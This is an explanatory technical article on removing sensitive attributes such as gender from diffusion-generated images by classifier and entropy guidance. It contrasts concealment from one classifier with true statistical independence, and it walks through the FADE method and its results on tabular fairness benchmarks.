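# Removing sensitive attributes from generated images by steered sampling: hidden from one classifier or gone?

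## How image generation is steered, and three aims called debiasing

A diffusion model, such as the widely used text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion, is a program that makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Steering uses a second program to push the result in a chosen direction at each step, without changing the generator itself. Researchers use steering, among other things, for what they call debiasing, which means changing how a sensitive attribute shows up in generated pictures. A sensitive attribute is a property, such as gender, race or age, that a picture can reveal and that somebody has reason to protect.

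One way to remove an attribute such as gender from a generated image uses a classifier, a program that takes an image and returns, for example, the probability that it shows a woman. The sampling process can adjust the image until that probability is one half. The image may then contain no signs of gender, or it may still contain signs that this classifier fails to detect.

### From noise to image

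Training starts from ordinary photographs. Take one, call it $x_0$, and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (random numbers from a bell curve, one for every pixel value). At step $t$ the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so that $x_t$ slides from photograph to static. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, describe the training objective as a simple squared error between the true noise and the predicted noise. Nothing in that objective mentions faces, let alone gender.

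Predicting noise is enough to generate images because the prediction can be converted into an estimate of a quantity called the score. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability density of images at noise level $t$, which is higher where noised photographs are more common. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$. It points in the direction, in the space of all pixel values, in which a small change makes the image more probable fastest. Flipping the sign of the network's noise prediction and dividing by the standard deviation of the noise gives an estimate of the score.

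*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) treats the noising as a continuous random process and uses an older mathematical result that such a process has an exact reverse, which depends on the data only through the score at each noise level. Sampling therefore begins with pure noise, estimates the score, takes a small step along it, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this progress as coarse to fine. Broad structure emerges early and detail late, so an outside signal can act on the image as it forms.

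### Classifier guidance

Suppose the generator produces portraits of all kinds and a user wants portraits with a label $y$, for instance "woman". The user then needs the score of $p(x|y)$ instead of the score of $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x|y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y|x) - \log p(y).$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so it vanishes when one takes the gradient with respect to $x$:

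$$\nabla_x \log p(x|y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y|x).$$

The generator already supplies $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. A classifier estimates the other term, $\log p(y|x)$. Because the classifier is also a neural network, software can compute how its output changes with each pixel, which gives the remaining gradient, $\nabla_x \log p(y|x)$.

In Dhariwal and Nichol's version, which made the technique standard, one step goes as follows. The generator looks at the current noisy image $x_t$ and returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the next, slightly cleaner one. The classifier looks at the same $x_t$ and returns the gradient of $\log p(y|x_t)$. The sampler then draws the next image from a Gaussian centred on

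$$\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y|x_t)$$

instead of on $\mu$. Every step repeats this, and neither network changes its weights. A classifier in this role is the guiding classifier.

The number $s$ sets how strongly the classifier influences sampling. When $s = 1$, the formula is Bayes' rule, unmodified. When $s$ is above 1, the images match the label more strongly but resemble one another more. *Generative Models* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, also notes this loss of diversity.

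In practice, the method mostly loses the exactness that its Bayesian derivation suggests. Lai and colleagues prove that if the classifier term is scaled or replaced with another loss, the images do not in general follow the distribution the formula appears to describe, even if the generator's score is perfect. Debiasing methods often make such replacements, so their output has to be measured rather than inferred from the formula.

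### Why the classifier needs help with noise

An ordinary gender classifier has only ever processed clean photographs. During most of the sampling run there is no clean photograph to give it.

In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small standard network to detect the attribute "female" in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces. They trained one copy only on clean images and the other on images with the diffusion model's noise added. The clean-trained copy fell to random guessing before step 100 of the 400-step noising process. Sampling goes through the same noise levels in reverse, so such a classifier can give almost no useful guidance for roughly the first three quarters of a run. The clean-trained copy's gradients also fluctuated from one step to the next.

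Dhariwal and Nichol train the classifier on noisy images at every noise level. This works, but it requires a special classifier for each generator and each attribute.

The alternative is to clean up the image first. The generator has just predicted the noise in $x_t$, and one can subtract that prediction and rescale:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

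This is the clean-image estimate, a one-step guess at the final image. In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave the estimate to off-the-shelf networks, including face recognition and object detection systems, and found it good enough to steer sampling without any retraining.

The clean image predicted from $x_t$ is only an estimate, in theory the average of all the clean images that $x_t$ could have come from. Late in the run those images are nearly alike, but early on they may include both men and women, and their average may not resemble any face the generator would produce. A gender classifier can return an ambiguous result on this estimate because it is a blend, regardless of what the finished image looks like.

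Vaeth and colleagues found that the estimate restored most of the lost accuracy but left the gradients less stable than noise training did. Averaging the gradients over many steps closed much of that gap. The estimate also costs a lot of memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the generator as well as the classifier. Bansal and colleagues ran into another difficulty: their guided images often came out with artifacts. They suspected that when a guiding network throws away too much information about the image, its gradient no longer has much to do with realism. A gender classifier boils a whole portrait down to a single number, so the worry applies to it with some force. (Their remedy was to add noise back and repeat the step several times.)

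*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a popular method that needs no classifier. Training randomly leaves out the label, so one network learns the score both with and without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two scores and moves in that direction.

Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, which is also how one builds an adversarial example, an image altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Part of Ho and Salimans's motive was a suspicion that guided images might score well on classifier-based quality measures simply because the sampling had been attacking classifiers of that kind. Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that they could raise the gradient scale by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial examples. That is reassuring for their purpose, making a picture of a given object look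 more like that object, but less so for debiasing, where the sampler may be pushing a classifier towards an output that favours no class.

### Attributes, probes and entropy

To find out whether an image reveals an attribute, researchers test how well a classifier, called a probe, can predict it. They either train the probe themselves or use an existing classifier. *FaceLinkGen* (2026), a study of privacy systems for face recognition, treats skin colour, age and gender as sensitive. It attaches a lightweight probe to an existing face network and trains the probe with ten passes over FairFace, a set of labelled faces. On unprotected images, the probe got gender right 94.29% of the time and race, in seven categories, 71.28%. Random guessing among seven categories would be right about 14% of the time, so 71% accuracy means the probe recovered a great deal of information about race. A similar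 figure for gender would be far less impressive, because random guessing between two categories is right half the time.

Probes sometimes disagree widely about the same images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared gender classifiers on portraits with neutral expressions from Stable Diffusion 2.1. On the portraits of women, DeepFace was right 51.1% of the time, InsightFace 80.9%, and FairFace (here a classifier that shares its name with the dataset) 96.8%. The women's gender was plainly visible, but a test using DeepFace alone could have suggested otherwise. DeepFace's errors came from a lean towards "man", as it classified 99.6% of the portraits of men correctly. The classifiers differed this much even though nobody had steered the images to hide gender from them.

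An error rate needs true labels. A sampler in the middle of making a face has none, so methods that aim for doubt use entropy, which needs only the classifier's own output. If a classifier gives probability $q$ to "woman" and $1-q$ to "man", the entropy of its prediction is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

When a prediction splits 99 to 1 between two groups, its entropy is 0.08 bits. At 90 to 10 it is 0.47 bits, and at 50/50 it reaches its maximum of 1 bit. With more than two groups, entropy is also highest when the prediction gives every group the same probability.

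Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is, not how wrong it is. A classifier can be certain and mistaken on every image, with entropy near zero. A program that ignores its input and returns 50/50 for every image, even for bearded faces, always has maximum entropy, so its entropy carries no information about the images.

### Three things called debiasing

Imagine a portrait generator that, given the word "firefighter", draws almost nothing but men. Three quite different projects could all promise to debias it.

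**Balancing** means showing men and women equally often. Out of a hundred firefighters, about fifty should be women, but each image may still show its subject's gender as clearly as a photograph would. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) does this with text guidance, choosing at random whether to steer each image towards "female" or "male". *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) steers a whole batch of faces towards a chosen ratio. *FairGen* (2025) also holds the output to a distribution that the user specifies, and leaves open which distribution is fair.

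**Making each single face ambiguous.** Here every one of the hundred firefighters should leave a viewer, or at least a classifier, unable to say. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FADE*, start from this idea: a sample with no sensitive information should leave a classifier with a uniform prediction, so their sampler maximises the classifier's entropy. (They tested it on tables of personal data and not on pictures.)

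**One aim is to alter a real person's picture so that the attribute cannot be recovered.** For example, a generator might redraw a woman's portrait so that recipients cannot work out her gender but still get what they need from the image. Yang and Ardakanian (2025), in *CLOAK*, set this goal for sensor recordings and, in one experiment, facial images. They want an outsider's guess about the private attribute to be close to random while the useful information is kept. They assume that the outsider may use any classifier, and their method does not need to know which. But they make a considerable concession by also assuming that the outsider does not know whether the data has been altered.

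It is easy to confuse these aims, and a classifier's average output can encourage the mistake. A set of fifty obvious women and fifty obvious men gives an average prediction of 50%, and so does a set of a hundred androgynous faces. The sets differ in the entropy of each prediction, which is close to zero in the balanced set and close to 1 bit in the androgynous one. An accurate probe does not interfere with balancing, and balancing even depends on one. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, check their proportions with a classifier. But for the redrawn portrait, an accurate probe means that the method has failed.

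Ambiguity and concealment also differ in whether there is a true gender to recover. An uploaded portrait shows a real person, so a probe's guess can be checked against that person's gender. An invented firefighter has no gender apart from the picture, so testing whether a probe can recover it requires a label from elsewhere, such as the gender the prompt asked for.

*PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) masks the faces in people's photographs before an image editor receives them, then tests what large vision models can still infer. Masking substantially reduced the inference of personal traits overall but had little effect on gender classification, probably because the models could still use hair and clothes.

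*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) offers encouraging evidence from a related problem involving face-recognition embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to match one face with another. It trained a transformation to maximise a classifier's entropy about gender, then trained four families of attackers on the transformed embeddings. The strongest attacker reached at most 52.5% accuracy averaged over the two groups, where chance is 50%. So maximising one classifier's uncertainty can defeat others too. This is less clear for images, because a sampler that adjusts pixels has far more ways to fool only the classifier guiding it.

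If a classifier consistently predicts gender correctly from the generated images, the attribute is certainly still there. If its predictions are uncertain, it is harder to tell whether the attribute is gone, especially when the sampler was steered to make that same classifier uncertain.

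## What it means for an attribute to be removed

### Whose attribute it is

A claim that gender has been removed from an image makes sense only if there was a gender to remove. When a portrait is redrawn, as in the work of Yang and Ardakanian, that is the gender of the person in the original.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues write in *Stable Bias* (2023) that the fictive people in images made from noise alone "have no inherent gender or ethnicity", so a researcher has to choose a label for them. One option is to use the label given to the generator as the sensitive attribute, S. Choi, Park and colleagues do this in *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism* (2024), where they compare the images their diffusion model makes when given one value of the attribute with those it makes when given the other.

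Another option is the label a viewer would assign. *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of people drawn by text-to-image systems, used four gender labels: female, male, "gender neutral" for people who could pass as either or neither, and "no gender information" for cases such as a person whose face is out of view. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), which used only synthetic faces, likewise treats its labels as reports of what annotators perceived. The viewer can also be software. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial image generators, words like "Men" refer to a classifier's output, not anybody's identity.

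"The information about gender in this image" is undefined until somebody picks one of these, much as a correlation between height and an unnamed second quantity would be.

The choice of definition can also reverse the conclusion about whether an attribute has been removed. A generator could ignore the words "woman" and "man" in its instructions and draw an unmistakable woman half the time and an unmistakable man the other half. Its images would carry no information about which word was used, yet any viewer could name the gender in each of them. Similarly, a privacy tool that replaces every uploaded portrait with one of a random stranger hides the uploader's gender perfectly, but every picture it returns still plainly shows a man or a woman.

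If S is a label that a viewer derives from the image, the image and S stay linked unless the viewer gives every image the same answer or answers at random. If that viewer is the guiding classifier, making its answer constant removes the attribute by definition, so we cannot ask whether the attribute is merely hidden from that classifier. A test of a steering method therefore needs an S from another source.

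### Independence

Once S is fixed, say 0 for men and 1 for women, removal has a short definition:

$$p(x\,|\,S=0) = p(x\,|\,S=1) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

Statisticians call an image and an attribute independent when each possible picture is exactly as likely to be generated for a man as for a woman. Choi and colleagues set this goal for their generated images.

Mutual information expresses the same condition as a number. Writing $X$ for the image as a random quantity,

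$$I(X;S) = H(S) - H(S\,|\,X).$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone looks at the image, which is 1 bit when the two groups are equally common. $H(S|X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, for an ideal observer who knows both image distributions exactly. With $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ as short forms for the two densities, and equal groups, Bayes' rule gives that observer a probability of

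$$P(S=1\,|\,x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)+p_1(x)}.$$

If this equals one half for every image, the mutual information is zero and the attribute is gone.

Steering methods and mutual information use the same entropy formula, but steering methods apply it to the probability a classifier returns, while mutual information applies it to the correct probability. The two probabilities can be equal. In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) train an image encoder against a classifier of the sensitive attribute. They prove that for a fixed encoder, the best possible classifier returns exactly the correct probability given the encoder's output. So a classifier's entropy would measure the right quantity if the classifier were trained to perfection on steered images. A guiding classifier trained on ordinary photographs does not meet that condition.

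Independence is a demanding standard, but it is worth having because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Under this theorem, nothing computed from an image can contain more information about S than the image does. If the image contains none, then cropping it, sharpening it or running a future network on it cannot recover any.

An image that is independent of gender can still reveal it when combined with other information. Suppose a generator gives a bright background to women over forty and men under forty, and a dark one to everybody else. If half of each gender is over forty, then half of the women and half of the men get bright backgrounds, so the background is independent of gender. But somebody who knows the sitter's age can tell the gender from the background. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage and found a case of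 it in the numerical summaries that networks make of chest X-rays. After a linear erasure method had treated the summaries, a probe could still detect which patients had a chest tube among those with the same diagnosis.

### The balanced error rate

Mutual information is hard to estimate for anything as large as an image, so researchers more often count a probe's mistakes. The usual count comes from work on hiring. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) imagine an employer, Alice, whose algorithm may not use a protected attribute such as gender. Bob has to check the algorithm without seeing it, so he tries to predict the protected attribute from Alice's other data. If he fails, Feldman and colleagues call the algorithm fair "with respect to Bob".

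They score Bob's predictor $f$ by its balanced error rate, or BER:

$$\mathrm{BER}(f) = \tfrac12\Big[P\big(f(X)=0\,|\,S=1\big) + P\big(f(X)=1\,|\,S=0\big)\Big].$$

The balanced error rate (BER) is the average of the error rate on women and the error rate on men, with each weighted equally. In a set of ninety women and ten men, a program that always answers "woman" is right 90% of the time, but its BER is 50%, which is chance.

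A data set is $\varepsilon$-fair if the balanced error rate $\mathrm{BER}(f) > \varepsilon$ for every function $f$ from the data to the attribute. Choi and colleagues adopt this definition for diffusion models because it does not depend on any particular classifier or further task. A function that always gives the same answer has a BER of 50%, so no data can be $\varepsilon$-fair at $\varepsilon = 50\%$. Complete removal therefore means $\varepsilon$-fairness for every $\varepsilon$ below 50%.

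Feldman and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the data set itself. If this is taken literally, no set of distinct portraits would pass, because a lookup table that pairs each picture with its label has a BER of zero. The definition makes sense for the distribution that the pictures come from, which in practice means scoring a probe on pictures it did not train on.

### The best possible probe

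"Every function" sounds unmanageable, but the best one is easy to describe. Any probe amounts to a set $A$ of images, the ones to which it answers "woman". Let $P_0(A)$ be the share of the men's images that fall in $A$ and $P_1(A)$ the share of the women's. The probe is wrong about the men inside $A$ and the women outside it, so

$$\mathrm{BER} = \tfrac12\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac12\big[1 - (P_1(A) - P_0(A))\big].$$

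A low error therefore needs a large difference $P_1(A) - P_0(A)$. Images with $p_1(x) > p_0(x)$ add to the difference and images with $p_1(x) < p_0(x)$ take away from it. The best set contains all of the former and none of the latter, which is to say that the best probe always names the group more likely to have produced the image. The difference it achieves is the total variation distance between the groups,

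$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \int |p_0(x) - p_1(x)|\,dx,$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. It follows that

$$\min_f \mathrm{BER}(f) = \tfrac12\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) proves this result. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) gives the same bound in terms of success: no adversary can be right more than $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$ of the time.

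The minimum runs over all functions, and a researcher only ever has a few of them. For any single probe $f$ the formula gives

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge |1 - 2\,\mathrm{BER}(f)|.$$

If a probe has a BER of 20%, the distance is at least 0.6, but a BER of 50% shows only that it is at least zero, which is true of any distance. One probe can therefore establish that an attribute leaks, but a probe's failure gives no upper bound on the leakage.

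Computing the distance directly would show whether the attribute is gone, but it requires both densities. Balunović and colleagues obtain them by transforming the data with normalizing flows, invertible networks that allow an exact calculation of how probable each output is. They worked with tables of the kind used for loans and insurance. Where they had to estimate the original distributions, the guarantee holds only for the estimates. In a toy problem with points in a plane, where perfect concealment was possible, they also trained an encoder against an adversary without this calculation, a hundred times from different random starts. The attribute rarely became unrecoverable. Researchers usually do not have the densities for steered images, so they rely on probes.

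### Two worked examples

Suppose a generator redraws portraits of real men and women, and let S be the gender of the person in the original. Gender shows in two measurable features. One is obvious, such as a beard or make-up, and is the only feature the guiding classifier uses. The other is faint, perhaps a slight difference in skin texture. On some scale, the faint feature is normally distributed in each group, with mean +1 for women, mean −1 for men, and standard deviation 1 for both.

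Steering now sets the obvious feature to zero in every image. The guiding classifier receives the same value for everybody, so its output cannot depend on gender and its BER is 50%. The best probe uses the faint feature, and because the two bell curves cross at zero, it predicts "woman" whenever the feature is positive. It misclassifies a woman only if her value is more than one standard deviation below her group's mean, which happens 15.9% of the time, and by symmetry it misclassifies men at the same rate. The probe is therefore right about 84% of the time on images where the guiding classifier does no better than chance. The total variation distance is 0.683, and $(1 - 0.683)/2$ gives the same 15.9% error rate. Just under half of the original bit of mutual information remains.

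A single feature of that size might be easy to find and remove. But the same 84% can also come from a hundred independent features with means of only +0.1 and −0.1, and a portrait can contain a great many such features. A probe that uses just one of them guesses right 54% of the time. Added together, the hundred features have means of +10 and −10 and a standard deviation of 10, so a probe that uses their sum is right 84% of the time.

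In the other example, the guiding classifier estimates the probability that a portrait shows a man. After steering, it returns 0.501 for every man and 0.499 for every woman. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.999997 bits out of a possible 1, so the steering would look almost perfectly successful if judged by average entropy. But the classifier's scores still separate the groups completely, because a threshold of 0.5 recovers every person's gender. The BER is zero and the total variation distance is 1.

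A classifier can score every steered image near one half and still separate the two groups perfectly, if one group always scores slightly higher. On ordinary photographs, such scores would be badly calibrated, because a classifier that is always right should give probabilities near 0 and 1. But steering changes the images and not the classifier, so its probabilities may not be correct for the steered images. Entropy depends only on how far each score is from one half, so it can be high even when the scores differ between the groups. The attribute is gone only if neither the scores nor anything else in the images differs between the groups.

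If we swap the two numbers, so that men get 0.499 and women 0.501, the classifier is wrong about everybody and its BER is 100%. The attribute still leaks, because with only two groups, reversing the classifier's answers makes them all correct. The inequality above also covers this case, giving a distance of 1. Any BER well away from 50%, in either direction, is evidence of leakage.

Roy and Boddeti illustrate one of their reasons for maximising entropy with an example of three groups, of which the first is correct. Suppose one classifier gives the groups probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another gives each group 0.33. A method that only lowers the probability of the correct group treats these predictions as equivalent, although the uneven one is more informative. However, their encoder is trained against a classifier that keeps learning, unlike a fixed guiding classifier.

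### Weaker standards

Full independence may be more than anyone needs. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the standard example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message has as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to any real eavesdropper.

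Their alternative begins with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of probes that an observer can actually use, for instance all neural networks of a certain size. Instead of the uncertainty left to an ideal observer, they take the uncertainty left to the best member of the family,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(S\,|\,X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](S)\big],$$

where $f[X](S)$ is the probability that the probe $f$, given the image, assigns to the true attribute. Subtracting this from the uncertainty that the family has without seeing the image, $H_{\mathcal V}(S)$, gives the usable information:

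$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to S) = H_{\mathcal V}(S) - H_{\mathcal V}(S\,|\,X).$$

When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, it is no greater than mutual information, provided that the family includes the probes that ignore the image and return fixed probabilities. The data processing inequality no longer applies, so processing an image can increase its usable information. Decryption creates usable information for someone who can read only plain text, and an edge filter or a better network could likewise make an unusable trace of gender in a portrait usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that total information can be high and usable information low when an encoding is highly nonlinear.

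The practical case for this standard is that one can measure it. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of an estimate from a finite sample when the family is not too complex, while estimates of mutual information are notoriously unreliable for high-dimensional data. The objection is that somebody has to guess the family in advance. On three data sets common in fairness research, none of them images, Xu and colleagues took features that others' methods had trained to hide an attribute from one family of neural networks and tried to recover the attribute with different families. The features hid the attribute well from the family used in training, but the other families could recover it.

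*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) calls data guarded when the usable information for a chosen family is below some small threshold. The most common family is linear probes, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Data are linearly guarded if no linear probe has a lower average penalty (for example, the negative logarithm in the formula above) than one that ignores the data. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing concepts from a network's internal features, proves that this holds exactly when every group has the same average features. For raw pixels, this would mean only that the average picture of the men equals the average picture of the women, whatever the individual pictures look like.

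Ravfogel and colleagues show that linearly guarded data can still reveal the attribute. Their data form four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, and the attribute alternates from one quadrant to the next. If the clusters are tight, equally large and at the corners of a square around the centre, both groups have the same average, so the data are linearly guarded. A straight line can still sort three of the four clusters correctly by cutting off one of them, for a BER of 25%, because guardedness limits the average penalty and not the number of mistakes. Multiplying the two coordinates sorts all four, since the product is positive for one group and negative for the other. The redrawn portraits with the faint feature are not even linearly guarded, because their averages are +1 and −1, and a simple linear probe would find the difference that the guiding classifier missed.

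Researchers can easily mistake evidence that meets a weak standard of removal for evidence that meets a strong one. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) removed components from a language model's summaries of short biographies and found that small nonlinear networks then predicted the writer's gender less accurately. They concluded that they had destroyed the information rather than hidden it, so that "no model can access it". Their result is stronger than one from linear probes, but it shows only that networks of that kind could use less of the information.

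## Steering towards a classifier's greatest uncertainty

A sampler can steer towards uncertainty about an attribute by following the gradient of a classifier's entropy uphill. FADE, the method of Lin and colleagues, does this to generate table rows describing invented people. The rows are meant for training fair prediction programs, such as one that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The steering doesn't depend on the data being tables, so the same formulas would apply to pixels.

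### Three stages

FADE first trains three networks on real records. A score model learns to generate records from noise, a label classifier predicts the outcome of interest, such as income, and the guiding classifier predicts the sensitive attribute S, such as gender.

The records come from several domains, which are sub-populations whose data differ. In Adult, a set of US census records, the domains are five racial categories. Lin and colleagues want networks that still work on a domain absent from the training data, so each training round imitates that situation. They split the domains into a support set and a query set. The networks take a trial step of gradient descent on the support set, and the updated networks then face the query set. The actual update lowers a weighted sum of both losses,

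$$\delta\,L_{\text{support}}(\Phi) + (1-\delta)\,L_{\text{query}}(\Phi'),$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the weights of all three networks, $\Phi'$ for the weights after the trial step, and $\delta$ for a number between 0 and 1. This is a form of meta-learning. It matters for the steering because a gender classifier fitted to the records of one racial group may give poor guidance on another.

The second stage is sampling, with the weights fixed. The user picks a label, say "high income", and the sampler starts from noise. At every step it adds two gradients to the score. The label classifier's gradient steers towards the chosen label, as in ordinary classifier guidance, and the guiding classifier's gradient steers towards higher entropy. Earlier methods generated the label as one more column of the table, and Lin and colleagues worried that steering for fairness would then corrupt the labels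 too.

Finally, they train an ordinary classifier with no fairness term in its loss on the synthetic records, then test it on data from real people in a domain not used in training.

### How entropy enters the sampler

Lin and colleagues start from a premise about debiased samples. If somebody trains a classifier to predict the sensitive group from such samples, its predictions should approach a uniform distribution. They build this into the sampler through an imaginary fairness signal $a$, whose probability they define as proportional to the entropy of the guiding classifier's prediction:

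$$p(a=\lambda\,|\,x_t) = \frac{\lambda\,H\big(p(S|x_t)\big)}{C_t}.$$

Here $C_t$ is a normalising constant. Bayes' rule then works as it does for any other label, so the sampler needs the gradient of the logarithm of this expression. The logarithm is $\log\lambda + \log H - \log C_t$, and only the middle term depends on $x_t$, so $\lambda$ drops out. In the sampler it is nevertheless back, as a multiplier:

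$$\nabla \log p(x_t) + \lambda\,\nabla\log H\big(p(S|x_t)\big) + \lambda_y\,\nabla \log p(y|x_t).$$

So the researcher chooses the strength $\lambda$, like the scale $s$ in classifier guidance, and the derivation gives no value for it. *Fair Data Generation via Score-based Diffusion Model* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the method, lists values of 100 for Adult and 30 and 50 for two other data sets, although the signal supposedly lies between 0 and 1. These values came from a search from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The value for Adult is at the top of that range, so a larger one might have worked better.

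The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. If the sampler followed its formula exactly, multiplying the gradient of $\log H$ by $\lambda$ would weight each possible record by $H^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the value the derivation gives if taken literally, a record that the classifier assigns to one group with 90% probability would keep 47% of the weight of a record at 50%, so the steering would hide very little. With $\lambda = 100$, even a record at 60% would keep only about 5%.

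### The force on a sample

For an attribute with two values, one can work out the push by hand. Let $p$ be the probability that the guiding classifier gives to "woman", and let $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. The logit is zero at $p = 0.5$, positive above it and negative below. With natural logarithms, the derivative of $H$ with respect to $p$ is $-\ell$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $\ell$ is $p(1-p)$. By the chain rule,

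$$\nabla \log H = -\left[\frac{\ell\,p(1-p)}{H}\right]\nabla \ell.$$

Moving the record along the gradient $\nabla\ell$ makes this classifier rate it as more likely to be a woman's. The minus sign reverses the push whenever the classifier favours "woman", and the bracket sets the strength of the push. An early version of the method by Lin, Zhao and colleagues made the signal's probability proportional to $e^H$, so it used the gradient of $H$, and its bracket was not divided by $H$.

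| Probability $p$ | Bracket for $\nabla\log H$ | Bracket for $\nabla H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.007 |

In the early version, the push almost vanished on the records that the classifier assigned to a group with the most certainty, which are the ones that need the most change. Taking the logarithm fixes this, because the bracketed term then rises towards 1 as the classifier becomes more certain.

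In both versions the push is zero at $p = 0.5$, so it stops as soon as this one classifier is undecided, regardless of what else remains in the sample. Near that point, it pulls the classifier's logit back towards zero in proportion to the logit's distance from zero.

The direction of the push is at least as important. The push always lies along $\nabla\ell$, so it cannot change anything that the guiding classifier ignores. In the earlier example of redrawn portraits, gender shows in an obvious feature, such as a beard, and in a faint one, such as skin texture. If the classifier uses only the beard, then $\nabla\ell$ has no component along skin texture, and the entropy term never acts on the texture, however large $\lambda$ is.

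The generator could remove some of the cues that the classifier misses. If beards and skin texture go together in the training photographs, a score model completing a beardless face will tend to generate a texture typical of beardless faces. This is probably the best reason to hope that entropy guidance removes more than the guiding classifier can detect. But it works only to the extent that the obvious feature predicts the faint one. In the example, texture varies with gender even among faces that look alike in every obvious way, so the sampler can still produce a typically male or typically female texture while the classifier outputs 50/50.

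Guidance needs a classifier that can handle partly denoised samples, as Dhariwal and Nichol's special classifiers showed. The guiding classifier that Lin, Zhao and colleagues describe is a small network of four linear layers. It takes only the record as input, not the noise level, and its training loss, as written, uses records with no noise added. The sampler still uses it from the first step to the last, so a prediction near 50/50 early in the run may mean only that the classifier cannot handle noisy records.

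### Results on tabular data

Lin and colleagues tested FADE on three datasets: Adult, where S is gender; Bank, which contains telemarketing records, with education levels as the domains; and records of stop-and-frisk searches by the New York police, with the five boroughs as the domains.

They judged the result mainly by the decisions of the final classifier. Write $\hat Y = 1$ when it predicts the favourable outcome, such as a high income, and $Y$ for the true outcome. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions:

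$$\Delta_{DP} = \big|P(\hat Y=1|S=0) - P(\hat Y=1|S=1)\big|.$$

If the classifier predicts a high income for 25% of men and 10% of women, the gap is 0.15. The equalized odds gap makes the same comparison among people with the same true outcome, and averages over the two outcomes:

$$\Delta_{EO} = \tfrac12\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \big|P(\hat Y=1|S=0,Y=y) - P(\hat Y=1|S=1,Y=y)\big|.$$

Zero is ideal for both. The table below gives the equalized odds gaps, averaged over the domains, with the final classifier's accuracy in brackets. The main competing method, FGAN, is older and trains its generator against a network trained to recover the sensitive group.

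| Method | Adult | Bank | Stop-and-frisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADE | 0.121 (84.6%) | 0.062 (80.8%) | 0.202 (58.1%) |
| FADE without the entropy push | 0.204 (85.2%) | 0.104 (82.5%) | 0.229 (60.7%) |
| FADE without the query set | 0.217 (81.6%) | 0.069 (80.1%) | 0.203 (57.6%) |
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.234 (84.3%) | 0.119 (82.6%) | 0.221 (59.1%) |
| FGAN | 0.132 (79.0%) | 0.065 (78.2%) | 0.215 (55.4%) |

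The entropy push lowers the equalized odds gap by about 40% on Adult and Bank, while accuracy falls by 0.6 points on Adult and 1.6 on Bank. The demographic parity gap also falls, from 0.177 to 0.089 on Adult and from 0.052 to 0.030 on Bank. FGAN is almost as fair on these two data sets but noticeably less accurate. On the police records the benefit is small: the gap shrinks by about 12% and accuracy drops by 2.6 points. The classifier is not very good there to begin with, and in the Bronx it is right 51.3% of the time.

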